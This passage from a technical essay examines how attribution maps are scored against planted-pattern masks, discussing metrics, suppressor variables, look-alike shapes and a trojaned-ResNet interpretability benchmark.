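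A single extreme pixel can have a similar effect. Suppose a map is 1 on the pattern, 10 on one stray pixel and 0 elsewhere. If the tester divides by the largest score, the pattern's scores drop to 0.1 and the distance is 4.6/64 = 0.072, which is worse than the blank map's. If the tester instead sets every score above 1 to 1, the distance is 1/64 = 0.016.

One way to avoid the problem is to use Pearson's correlation, which compares how the scores and the mask vary around their averages $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{m}$:

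$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2}}$$

The hazy map equals 0.1 plus 0.9 times the mask, so its correlation with the mask is exactly 1. The one-pixel map has a correlation of 0.49, and the two maps that miss the pattern each have −0.07. The blank map's correlation is undefined because its scores do not vary.

The right way to treat negative scores depends on the attribution method. For occlusion, a negative score means that covering the pixel raised the class score, so the pixel counted against the class. The harvester in the trojaned photograph, for example, might count against "tench". For a plain gradient, a negative score only means that a darker pixel would raise the output, and the pixel may be just as important as one with a positive score, so taking absolute values makes sense. Doing the same for occlusion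 would mix evidence for and against "tench", and setting negative scores to zero would be safer.

The sign of a map's values can greatly change its score. A map with 1 on two pixels of the pattern, −1 on the other two and 0 elsewhere has an L1 distance of 4/64 from the mask, the same as the blank map, and its correlation with the mask is 0. The absolute values of the same map match the mask exactly.

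| Measure | Does multiplying all scores by a positive constant change it? | Does adding a constant to all scores change it? | Can taking absolute values change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean L1 distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overlap of the brightest pixels | No | No | Yes |
| Intersection over union, fixed threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share inside the mask | No | Yes | No, the formula already does so |
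| Histogram intersection and earth mover's distance, after division by totals | No | Yes | Yes, and they need scores without negatives |
| Correlation | No | No | Yes |

Some versions of earth mover's distance skip the division by totals. The version that Bylinskii and colleagues give moves as much earth as it can match, then adds a penalty equal to any difference between the totals multiplied by the longest distance in the image. That distance is 9.9 pixels in the example. On the raw scores, the blank map is 4 units short and gets a penalty of 39.6, while the hazy map has 6 units too many and gets 59.4, so the blank map again scores better. Two papers may therefore report different earth mover's distances for the same map.

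### The benchmark with sixteen methods

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, by Stephen Casper and six colleagues, shows how much these choices matter in practice. The group tested whether interpretability tools help people find bugs in a network, and planted the bugs so they would know what was there to find. An early version of the paper, from February 2023, scored attribution maps by L1 distance, while the version published later that year used correlation.

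They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 12 trojans of three types, four of each.

1. Patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted into a photograph. A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog", for example.
2. Style trojans respond to a change in the texture of the whole image. Any photograph redrawn in the style of elephant skin becomes "ice cream".
3. Natural feature trojans respond to an object that was already in the photograph. The group relabelled about one image in 1,500 for each of these, so that a picture containing a fork, for instance, became "cicada".

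The patch trojans worked on 92% to 98% of the validation images, the style trojans on 82% to 100%, and the natural feature trojans on only 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. Half of the patch and style trojans applied to any photograph, and half applied only to photographs of one class. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an orangutan but was meant not to change the labels of other objects.

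For the attribution test, the group used only patch trojans, which have a definite position. Each patch was 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, placed at random, with random colour changes and added noise. The group also blurred the patch edges so that the network couldn't simply learn to respond to a sharp border.

The 16 methods came from Captum, a software library of attribution methods. Ten use gradients or similar backward passes, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation. The other six change the input and observe the output, including occlusion, LIME and two estimates of Shapley values. The group scaled every map to lie between −1 and 1 and averaged the results over 100 images.

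The early version compared the methods with two trivial maps, a blank one and one from an edge detector. The edge detector uses only the image, not the model, so a method that cannot beat it has given little evidence of explaining the model. (*Feature salience* also uses edge filters as controls.) Most methods beat the edge detector on most images, but all except occlusion, one of the oldest and simplest methods in the set, did worse than the blank map almost every time.

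Casper's group noted that a map can score worse than a blank map and still be informative, since a person can notice that the trigger matters without seeing its whole footprint highlighted. They also noted that the blank map is a weak baseline, because a map with only one bright pixel, on the trigger, would score better. That makes a method's failure to beat it look worse.

But L1 distance made this comparison demanding for ordinary maps, which spread some attribution over the whole image. A patch of this size covers 8.2% of the image, so the blank map's distance is 0.082. To beat it, a map without negative scores needs an average score on the patch more than 11 times its average elsewhere. A map that was ten times brighter on the smiley face would still have a larger distance than the blank map, although anyone looking at it would see the face. Negative scores make the blank map even harder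 to beat, because methods such as integrated gradients often give a speckle of positive and negative scores, which partly cancel inside the patch but add up outside it. The methods' failure to beat the blank map in nearly all cases is therefore weak evidence that they missed the trigger.

The published version avoids much of this problem by using correlation, which does not depend on the scale of the scores. It drops the blank map, keeps the edge detector, and repeats the test on a second network, VGG-19. The results are still poor. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling beat it by modest amounts on average. The other ten methods did not beat it on average.

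The methods look worse against the edge detector under correlation than they did under L1 distance. This is probably because an edge map is bright all over a busy photograph, which greatly increases its L1 distance, so a method could beat it just by producing a fainter map. Correlation removes that advantage. The later result is the stronger evidence against the methods, but it still depends on sign and assumes that the network uses the whole patch and that nothing else in the photograph resembles the patch.

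The group concluded that attribution methods work poorly for debugging even when the user has images that contain the trigger. It found tools that synthesise new inputs more useful, because they don't need such images. To test those tools, the group showed people their output and asked which of eight triggers it resembled. With the best single tool, people chose the right trigger 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

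This comparison is indirect because the two kinds of tool were tested differently. Nobody asked people to name the trigger from an attribution map, and a map with a low correlation might have been enough for them to spot a smiley face in the photograph. The stronger part of the argument, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that an attribution map can only highlight a trigger present in the image, so a user with no triggered images would learn nothing about the trojan from any of the 16 methods.

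Occlusion may not do as well on other patterns either. Casper's group warns that it is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues got opposite results, with guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients among the best methods and LIME among the worst. They say methods that cover parts of the image did poorly because covered images are unlike the training data. The two studies used different networks, images, shapes and measures, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

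## Why must nothing else in the image resemble the pattern?

All the distance measures above treat attribution outside the reference mask as an error. This is fair only if the model ignores everything outside the mask, and other shapes in the image can break this assumption. The model may respond to a look-alike, in which case an accurate map has to mark it. Look-alikes in the training images may lead the model to rely only on the small part of the pattern that differs from them. A distractor that overlaps the pattern, even one that looks nothing like it, may also help the model remove noise from the pattern's pixels.

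### Look-alikes that trigger the model

In the 8-by-8 example, the model relied on a 2-by-2 pattern in the centre. If a 2-by-2 block in the bottom right corner also triggers the same response, the accurate map is 1 on both blocks and 0 elsewhere, but the reference mask is still 1 only on the central block.

| Map | Mean L1 distance (lower is better) | Overlap of the 4 brightest pixels | Intersection over union at threshold 0.5 | Share inside the mask | Earth mover's distance in pixels (lower is better) |
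|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocks (accurate) | 0.0625 | 0.5 on average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.12 |
| Central block only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One-pixel | 0.047 | 0.29 on average | 0.25 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Blank | 0.0625 | 0.06 on average | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

The map that misses half of what the model relies on gets a perfect score on every measure. The accurate map has an L1 distance of 4/64, the same as the blank map. Making the accurate map fainter doesn't reduce this distance. If its value is $c$ on both blocks, with $c$ between 0 and 1, the total error is $4(1-c)$ on the pattern plus $4c$ on the look-alike, which is always 4. The one-pixel map leaves out seven of the eight pixels but scores better than the accurate map on three of the five measures.

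Earth mover's distance also penalizes an accurate map more when the look-alike is farther from the pattern. Half of the map's mass has to move from the look-alike to the pattern, so the distance is half the gap between the two shapes. It is 2.12 pixels for a look-alike in the corner and 1 pixel for one that touches the pattern, although the map is equally accurate in both cases. If the tester places the pattern at random, as Casper's group did with their patches, the penalty changes from image to image even when the look-alike stays in the same place.

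Some methods would not mark both blocks. If either block alone is enough for the full class score, occlusion fails as the deletion test did with the two bicycle wheels. It gives both blocks a score of zero, so its result is the same as a blank map's. Shapley values divide the credit equally between the blocks. Neither result is wrong by the method's definition of importance, but scoring against the mask penalises both.

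The harm depends on how common look-alikes are. If one test image in a hundred contains one, the average score of an accurate method barely changes. In a trojaned model, a strong enough look-alike would switch the answer even on photographs without the trigger, so high accuracy on those photographs means that such look-alikes are rare. High accuracy doesn't rule out weaker look-alikes, which can raise the model's score for "tench" without making it the highest.

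### Look-alikes in the training images

Adding look-alikes to the training set with their true labels, to teach the model to ignore them, can make the reference mask too large.

Suppose the 2-by-2 pattern has three yellow pixels and one red pixel, and many ordinary training images contain plain yellow blocks of the same size, so yellow no longer predicts the false label. If nothing else in the images is red, the model can rely on the red pixel alone, and the accurate map is the one-pixel map in the table. That map's intersection over union with the mask is only 0.25, while a map that marks the whole block scores 1, even though the model does not use three quarters of the block.

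Which part of the pattern the model uses depends on the look-alikes in the training images. If those images also contained stray red pixels, the model would have to detect red next to yellow, so it would use more of the pattern. A mask that is correct for one training set can therefore be wrong for another, even when the pattern is the same.

The classes in a benchmark can also resemble each other. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) trained models to distinguish two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, as in Tetris. The T and the L both have three blocks in a row. The fourth block joins the middle of the row in a T and one end of it in an L. In one version of the task, the shapes can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. A network can then distinguish them by where the fourth block joins the row, without using the far end of an L, but the mask covers all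 four blocks of both shapes.

A dataset of brain scans in *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) probably has the same problem. Each scan contains three to five artificial lesions, and the task is to classify them as round or irregular. The lesions differ in outline, so a network could rely on their borders alone, but the mask also includes their interiors.

Clark and colleagues accept that a model may use only part of the tetromino and that a map of this part would be equally correct, so one of their measures is the share of attribution that falls inside the mask. This measure doesn't penalize an accurate map for leaving out the rest of the tetromino but, as with the watermarked birds, it also gives a full score to a map of the wrong part.

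### Distractors that cancel noise

A distractor can matter to a model without resembling the pattern at all. The simplest case has two pixels and a label $z$ that is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first pixel contains the label plus a disturbance $d$, such as a change in the lighting, and the second contains only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The disturbance is independent of the label, so $x_2$ by itself says nothing about $z$. A linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ has the output

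$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w_1 z + (w_1 + w_2)\,d$$

If $d$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared difference between this output and the label is

$$(1 - w_1)^2 + (w_1 + w_2)^2\sigma^2$$

This is zero only when $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. The best model subtracts the second pixel from the first and recovers the label exactly. It gives both pixels weights of the same size, although only one pixel is related to the label.

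If $d$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a model that uses only $x_1$ gets 84% of the labels right, one that uses only $x_2$ gets 50%, and one that uses both gets 100%. This makes $x_2$ a suppressor variable. The untouched centre of a blurred bird photograph may be one too.

Most attribution methods give the suppressor a nonzero score. If $z = 1$ and $d = 0.7$, the pixels are 1.7 and 0.7. The gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give 1.7 and −0.7 with a reference value of zero. Setting negative scores to zero would hide the suppressor in this image, but not in every image. If $d = -0.7$ instead, the pixels are 0.3 and −0.7 and these three methods give scores of 0.3 and 0.7, so the suppressor's score is positive and higher than the first pixel's.

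Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a more general case, in which both pixels contain noise with correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The best weights then satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

If the noise in the informative pixel is three times as strong as in the suppressor and the correlation is 0.9, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times that of the informative pixel. Keeping only the top-ranked pixels would therefore not remove suppressors. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual forms of SHAP all gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise was correlated. So did a deletion test, because removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse.

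Methods that use the statistics of the training data can avoid this. One of them, which the paper calls Pattern, scores each pixel by its covariance with the model's output. In the two-pixel example, the output is $z$, so the covariance is 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second.

A translucent stamp gives a network reason to use pixels outside the mask. Suppose a watermark of colour $\Delta$ and opacity $\alpha$ covers part of a plain sky of brightness $b$. A covered pixel has the value $(1-\alpha)b + \alpha\Delta$, and a neighbouring pixel outside the watermark has the value $b$. The difference between them is $\alpha(\Delta - b)$ if there is a watermark and 0 if there isn't, so a network can detect a faint watermark more reliably by also using the surrounding sky, which the mask leaves out. An opaque stamp gives the network much less reason to do this, because the covered pixels contain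 none of the photograph.

The watermark can also be the suppressor. *Feature salience* points out that a network may learn to subtract a watermark that carries no information about the class, to make the animal underneath easier to detect.

### Is it an error to highlight a suppressor?

Stefan Haufe's research group in Berlin produced much of the work on this problem. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues say that a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property and regard it as necessary, though not sufficient, for most uses of attribution.

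Their main argument is that people can misread the maps. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model subtracts the part of blood pressure that age explains. A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor, or may know that it isn't and reject a sound model. Similarly, a hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex only to remove its effect from another input. A high score for sex would then look like evidence of discrimination, even though the model is doing the opposite.

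The argument for marking the suppressor is that the model does use it. The weight of $x_2$ is −1, and without that pixel the accuracy drops from 100% to 84%. Marking it also helps with debugging. Suppose the model is deployed somewhere new, where $x_2$ contains a different disturbance of the same strength, unrelated to the one in $x_1$. The model now adds noise instead of removing it, and its accuracy falls to 76%, below the 84% it would reach without $x_2$. An engineer looking for the cause would want a map that marks the suppressor.

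The Haufe group concedes part of this. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) separate features that influence the model from features related to the label, and they put the suppressor only in the first group. They accept that knowing the influential features may help with debugging, but argue that nobody can interpret this influence correctly without also knowing how the inputs are related in the training data.

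Haufe and colleagues go further and question what "using a feature" means. If the lighting changes, $x_1$ and $x_2$ change together and the model's output stays the same, so in that sense the model doesn't use the lighting. If someone edits only $x_2$, the output changes. So the two sides disagree partly because one is considering a change to the scene and the other a change to a single pixel.

Defining importance as association with the label also has a problem. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two pixels is bright, and each pixel is bright half the time, independently of the other. Neither pixel alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it. Under a strict version of the definition, a method would not be allowed to highlight either pixel. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the same objection to measures that consider one feature at a time, although it shares the concern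 about suppressors.

One of the tetromino tasks is of this type. Every image contains both a T and an L, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether both shapes differ from the background in the same direction. Any single pixel of the T is bright in half the images of each class, so it has no association with the label. Clark and colleagues still include such pixels in the mask, under a broader definition that also admits features related to the label "by construction". That is sensible, but the mask in this task then no longer follows from the rule of statistical association.

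For a planted-pattern test, the case for marking suppressors is stronger, because the test is meant to check whether a map shows what the model relied on. A map that leaves out a pixel with a weight of −1 is incomplete for that purpose. The group's benchmarks instead test whether a user can take a highlighted region as evidence of a link with the label. That also matters, especially in medicine, but a low score on those benchmarks doesn't show that a method misdescribed the model.

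### How suppressors affect benchmark scores

Wilming and colleagues extended the two-pixel example to images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal is two blobs, in the upper left corner and the lower left. The distractor is also two blobs, in the upper left and upper right, and its strength varies from image to image independently of the class. The two patterns overlap in the upper left, where a model can use the upper right blob to cancel the distractor. The mask covers only the two signal blobs, and any attribution to the right half of the image counts as an error.

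The group generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images each, added correlated noise to every pixel and trained linear classifiers. At the strongest signal level, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The group scored each map by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores levelled off at about 0.6 for LIME and for two methods that shuffle a pixel's values. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, did moderately well. The Pattern method and three related ones came close to a perfect score.

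Some methods gave more importance to the distractor in the upper right than to the signal in the lower left. This makes more sense as a description of the classifier than as an attempt to find the signal, because the classifier may need large weights on the distractor to cancel it out in the blob where it overlaps the signal. In a supplementary experiment, the group removed the lower left blob, so the classifiers had to extract the signal from the overlap. The methods then had even more trouble rejecting the distractor.

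The classifiers were linear, so their weights could be inspected directly. A plain gradient reproduces these weights exactly, yet it still scores lower for highlighting the upper right blob. The experiment is therefore good evidence that common methods highlight pixels unrelated to the label, but it is not evidence that the model ignores those pixels.

The high scores of the Pattern family need similar care. Two of its methods that produce a map for each image did best on individual images, but their maps were close to their averages over the whole dataset and barely reflected the image they were supposed to explain. This is not a problem when the signal is always in the same place, but on the tetromino tasks, both methods did worse when the shapes' positions varied than when they were fixed.

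Those tasks extend the idea to larger images and nonlinear models. Clark and colleagues made 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each dataset. They combined four classification problems with three backgrounds: independent noise at every pixel, smooth noise and ImageNet photographs. In smooth noise, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a model can cancel most of the noise in a pixel just inside the tetromino by subtracting a background pixel just outside it. This doesn't work with independent noise.

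The group tested 16 attribution methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. In most cases, scores were lower on smooth noise than on independent noise. For the moving tetrominoes, the share of attribution inside the mask fell especially clearly. This measure ignores omissions, so a model that used only part of the tetromino could not have caused the fall. The attribution must have spread to the background, as one would expect if the networks used the background to cancel noise.

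The comparison is imperfect, though, because the group adjusted the strength of the tetrominoes separately for each background to reach an average accuracy of at least 80%. In three of the four problems, the tetrominoes were weaker on smooth noise, which could lower the scores even without suppressors. For the moving shapes, the setting was 0.575 on independent noise and 0.375 on smooth noise. The fourth problem, with two shapes of equal or opposite sign, used 0.1 on both.

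A Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that does not use the model, beat nearly all the methods on two of the problems when the background was smooth. But this background gave the filter an unusual advantage. The group blurred the noise with a width of 10 pixels and the tetrominoes with a width of only 1.5, so the tetromino's edges were by far the sharpest in the image. And if the networks did use the surrounding noise, an accurate map would have to mark it and could therefore score lower than the filter.

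The group's platform, EXACT, brings these datasets together so that researchers can submit new attribution methods and compare their scores on a leaderboard. It supplies the trained models, which makes the comparison consistent. Clark and colleagues say that the models should ideally learn only the patterns in the mask, but that in practice they also use other features, such as suppressors. They infer this from the attribution maps, which is a problem when the maps are being tested, because attribution outside the mask could come from a model that uses the background or from a method that marks it wrongly.

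A method can be designed to do better on these terms. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) starts from a local linear approximation of the model, such as the one LIME produces, and converts its weights in much the same way as Pattern does. After extensive tuning on the tetromino data, this method consistently beat the others and gave less attribution to unrelated pixels. That is an improvement for finding regions linked to the label, but the conversion may hide some of the pixels the model depends on.

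### The same lesions on two backgrounds

If a background can change what the model uses, it can also change which attribution method looks best. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) tested this by placing identical artificial lesions on Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics, and on slices of real brain scans. They gave the noise images the outline of a brain to keep the two sets as similar as possible.

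The images were 140 by 192 pixels. Those in one class had no lesions, and those in the other had two round lesions, each 10 pixels across. The group trained a convolutional network three times on each set of 42,000 images. The average accuracy was 98.3% on Perlin noise and 94.2% on brain scans. The group then took the best network for each background and scored the maps of 200 images with lesions.

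The ranking of the methods changed with the background. Plain gradients did relatively well on both brain scans and noise. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation did well on brain scans but less well on noise, while PatternNet did better on noise. Guided backpropagation and PatternNet reproduced much of the background in their maps. The group suggests that such methods are sensitive to simple visual features like edges, which would make their errors depend on the scene behind the lesion.

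A difference between the networks could also be responsible. Each background had its own network, and the one trained on brain scans may have relied on different pixels because it had to distinguish lesions from similar-looking structures in brain tissue.

In maps of healthy images, plain gradients and two other methods highlighted lesions that did not exist, mostly on the brain scans. The methods may have been wrong, or some spot in the brain may have looked enough like a lesion to raise the network's score for "lesion" without changing its answer, in which case the maps were right. The group scored only images with lesions, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

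### Shapes on a crowded page

The same difficulty affects the *Where's Waldo?* dataset of Domeniconi and colleagues, whose networks named the planted shapes with about 99% accuracy. Because all six classes share the same backgrounds, the group concludes that an attribution map that includes the background is definitely wrong. But a crowded scene can easily contain a ball or a triangular flag, and it is unclear whether 99% accuracy rules out the network responding to such lookalikes.

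High accuracy rules out that shapes in the scene often decide the answer. The argument about the bird photographs applies here too, with six classes instead of two. If the scene alone decided the answer on a share $s$ of the pages, the accuracy would be at most $1 - \tfrac{5}{6}s$, so an accuracy of 99% limits $s$ to about 1.2%.

High accuracy doesn't rule out that scene shapes contribute to the score. Suppose a planted shape adds 10 to the score for its class, and a ball in the scene adds 3 to the score for "filled circle". In an image with a planted triangle, "triangle" scores 10 and "filled circle" scores 3. If the other four classes score zero, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%. The network classifies such images correctly, and further training has little error left to correct. In an image with a planted filled circle, the correct class scores 13. Since 3 of that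 comes from the ball, an accurate map would put 23% of its attribution outside the mask.

So the mask can be wrong even when the background doesn't predict the label. A ball in the scene doesn't predict which shape the tester planted, just as the second pixel in the earlier example doesn't predict the label, but the network's score can still depend on it. Testing whether it does would require checking the network's scores as well as its answers, for example on pages with no planted shape. Domeniconi and colleagues don't report such a test.

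The effect on their results may still be modest. They compare maps with masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the map is proportional to the mask. If the ball is the same size as the planted circle, an accurate map that scores the circle and the ball in the ratio 10 to 3 has a similarity of 0.96. A measure such as the share of the score inside the mask would fall further, from 100% to 77%.

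Training on these crowded pages probably teaches the networks to ignore many of the drawn shapes, since responding strongly to them would lead to wrong answers. But the networks may then identify the planted shapes by something the drawings lack, such as a perfectly flat colour or a clean digital edge. They also have to tell the planted shapes apart, and a square differs from a triangle mainly at its corners. A network that relied on flat colour and the number of corners could reach 99% accuracy without using most of each shape. The mask covers the whole shape, so it would then be too large.

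## Why must the pattern contain no removable part?

Training rewards a network for the right answer, which it can often give using only part of a pattern. For example, a model may recognise the yellow square by its top row alone, in which case an accurate map leaves most of the reference mask blank. Minimality is meant to prevent this, but it works only together with uniqueness. Explaining why requires an exact definition of what it means for a model to need a pixel.

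### Sufficient sets and necessary pixels

A tester can check whether a group of pixels matters by hiding the rest of the image or by hiding the group itself. These two tests can give different results.

Let $I$ be the set of all pixels in the image, $M$ the pixels of the pattern, and $f(S)$ the model's answer when only the pixels in a set $S$ are visible. The answer for the full image is $c = f(I)$. A set $S$ is sufficient if $f(S) = c$, and a minimal sufficient set if no proper subset of it is sufficient. A pixel $p$ is necessary if hiding it alone changes the answer, that is, if $f(I \setminus \{p\}) \neq c$.

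Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, define an explanation of a classifier's answer as a minimal sufficient set, an idea they adapted from Halpern and Pearl's theory of when one event causes another. They note that an image can have several such explanations. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses a graded version, in which the visible part must keep at least 90% of the original class score, and adds that ordinary photographs often have more than one minimal set.

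*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) describes two regions that a map could aim to show. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification on its own. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In the paper's photograph of seals, the sufficient region is tiny and shows only one seal, yet the classifier is over 90% confident in "seal". The destroying region is much larger, because it has to remove the evidence from every seal.

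A set can also pass both tests. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a set complete if it gives the answer by itself, its removal changes the answer, and no smaller set inside it does both. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, use these sets to examine tumour classifiers and note that they are less informative when the answer is "no tumour", since hiding parts of a scan cannot locate something that isn't there. The same problem arose with the bird photographs that had no watermark.

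All these definitions depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Dabkowski and Gal point out that painting a region green may supply evidence for "grass", and so raise the score of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. Planted patterns allow better replacements. The tester can hide the pattern by restoring the original photograph, or keep only the pattern by stamping it onto other photographs. Stamping fits Kelly and Chockler's definitions, which allow replacement values from another image.

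The checks on a trojaned model measure whether the whole trigger is enough to produce the false label. In the 18 models that Lin and colleagues trained with a single trigger, 82% to 100% of stamped photographs got the false label. These figures don't show whether half the trigger would have worked as well.

### Why the two requirements belong together

If the pattern $M$ is the only minimal sufficient set in the image, then every sufficient set contains all of $M$, so every pixel of $M$ is necessary.

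1. Take any sufficient set $S$. Among the sufficient sets inside $S$, which include $S$ itself, choose one with the fewest pixels and call it $T$.
2. No smaller set inside $T$ can be sufficient, because it would also lie inside $S$ and have fewer pixels than $T$. So $T$ is a minimal sufficient set. Since $M$ is the only one, $T = M$, and $S$ contains $M$.
3. Now hide one pixel $p$ of the pattern and leave the rest of the image visible. The visible set $I \setminus \{p\}$ does not contain all of $M$, so by step 2 it is not sufficient. The answer changes, which makes $p$ necessary.

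The same proof works if the units are small blocks instead of single pixels.

A pattern can be minimal, meaning it has no removable part, without any of its pixels being necessary. In the 8-by-8 image with a look-alike in the corner, the central block is minimal because the model recognises it only when all four of its pixels are visible. But the look-alike is a second minimal sufficient set. Hiding a pixel in either block leaves the other block intact and the answer unchanged, so none of the eight pixels is necessary.

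Uniqueness alone is not enough either. If the model detects the yellow square by its top row and nothing else in the image triggers the detection, only the 20 pixels in that row are necessary, out of the square's 400.

The proof applies only if uniqueness also rules out mixtures of pattern and background. Suppose the model outputs "tench" whenever it detects a 2-by-2 yellow block, and the pattern lies directly left of two yellow pixels of hay. The right half of the pattern and the two hay pixels form another yellow block. The hay alone could not trigger the model, but the mixture can, so the left half of the pattern is no longer necessary.

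The proof also leaves open whether a pixel outside the pattern can be necessary. Hiding such a pixel leaves the whole pattern visible, but the label might still change, because an image classifier's label does not always stay the same when more of the image is shown. Kelly and Chockler show a small set of pixels that a ResNet-50 labels "ladybug". Adding no more than 20 pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt, although the model labels the full photograph "ladybug". In a stamped photograph, some background pixel might similarly prevent another part of the scene from overriding the trigger.

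A stricter definition, which Kelly and Chockler also consider, rules this out by requiring a set of pixels to produce the answer under every masking in a chosen collection. If the pattern gives "tench" whichever other pixels are hidden, hiding one pixel outside it cannot change the answer, so the necessary pixels are exactly those in the reference mask.

Under these conditions, the model predicts "tench" when the whole pattern is visible and another class otherwise. Every pattern pixel has the same role, and no other pixel affects the prediction. If the output being explained is 1 for "tench" and 0 for anything else, hiding one pixel at a time gives each pattern pixel a score of 1, and Shapley values give each one $1/|M|$. Both maps are zero elsewhere, so both are multiples of the reference mask. A mask of zeros and ones can therefore be a fair reference for methods that define importance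 differently. A real class score changes gradually, so it may still be correct for some pattern pixels to score higher than others.

### Two pixels and two rules

When the pattern has interchangeable parts, methods disagree even when they work correctly. The smallest example has two pixels, each either on (1) or off (0). Both are on in the image, and hiding a pixel turns it off. The OR rule outputs 1 if at least one pixel is on, and the AND rule outputs 1 only if both are on.

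Occlusion compares the full image with the same image with one pixel hidden. Under OR, hiding either pixel leaves the output at 1, so both scores are 0. Under AND, hiding either pixel drops the output from 1 to 0, so both scores are 1.

A pixel's Shapley value is its contribution to the output, averaged over the two orders in which the pixels can be added. Under OR, the first pixel added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Under AND, the first changes nothing, and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each pixel comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is ½ under both rules.

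Gradients need a smooth function. Writing OR as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and AND as $x_1x_2$ gives the right output for all four combinations. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$ under OR and $x_2$ under AND, which is 0 and 1 when both pixels are on. Integrated gradients with an all-off reference average these values along the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$:

$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

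| Method or definition | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Plain gradients | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Smallest sufficient region | Either pixel | Both pixels |
| Smallest destroying region | Both pixels | Either pixel |
| Complete set | Both pixels | Both pixels |

If the OR pair is a planted pattern, its mask covers both pixels. Shapley values get a perfect score once the tester has rescaled the map, occlusion produces a blank map, and a tool that returns a smallest sufficient region marks one of the two pixels. Each result is correct by its method's own definition, so ranking the methods by distance from the mask would favor one definition over the others without showing which method had made a mistake.

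Under AND, all four scoring methods mark both pixels equally, and so does a tool that searches for a sufficient region. But a tool that searches for the smallest destroying region can stop after a single pixel, because every pixel is necessary and hiding any one is enough. Even a minimal and unique pattern is therefore the wrong reference for this tool. Dabkowski and Gal avoid the problem in their own method by searching for a region that passes both tests.

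Shapley values and integrated gradients also give the same map under both rules. A user cannot tell from a map that matches the mask perfectly whether the model responds only to the whole pattern or to any part of it.

### A square with spare pixels

Redundancy also distorts the score even when all methods agree. Suppose the pattern in an 8-by-8 image is a 4-by-4 square, but the model uses only the 2-by-2 block in its top left corner. Occlusion, gradients and Shapley values can all identify those four pixels, and the correct map is 1 on them and 0 elsewhere. The reference mask is 1 on all 16 pixels of the square, so the correct map is scored as missing 12 of them.

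| Map | Mean L1 distance (lower is better) | Overlap of the 16 brightest pixels | Intersection over union at threshold 0.5 | Share inside the mask | Earth mover's distance in pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner the model uses (correct) | 0.19 | 0.40 on average | 0.25 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Opposite corner (wrong) | 0.19 | 0.40 on average | 0.25 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Whole square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
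| Blank | 0.25 | 0.25 on average | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

The correct map leaves 12 of the square's 16 pixels unmarked, so its L1 distance over the 64-pixel image is 12/64 and its intersection over union is 4/16 = 0.25. A map that marks the whole square scores perfectly on both measures, although three quarters of what it marks is irrelevant to the model. Even a map that marks the square plus a one-pixel border around it, 36 pixels in total, has a higher intersection over union than the correct map, at 16/36 = 0.44.

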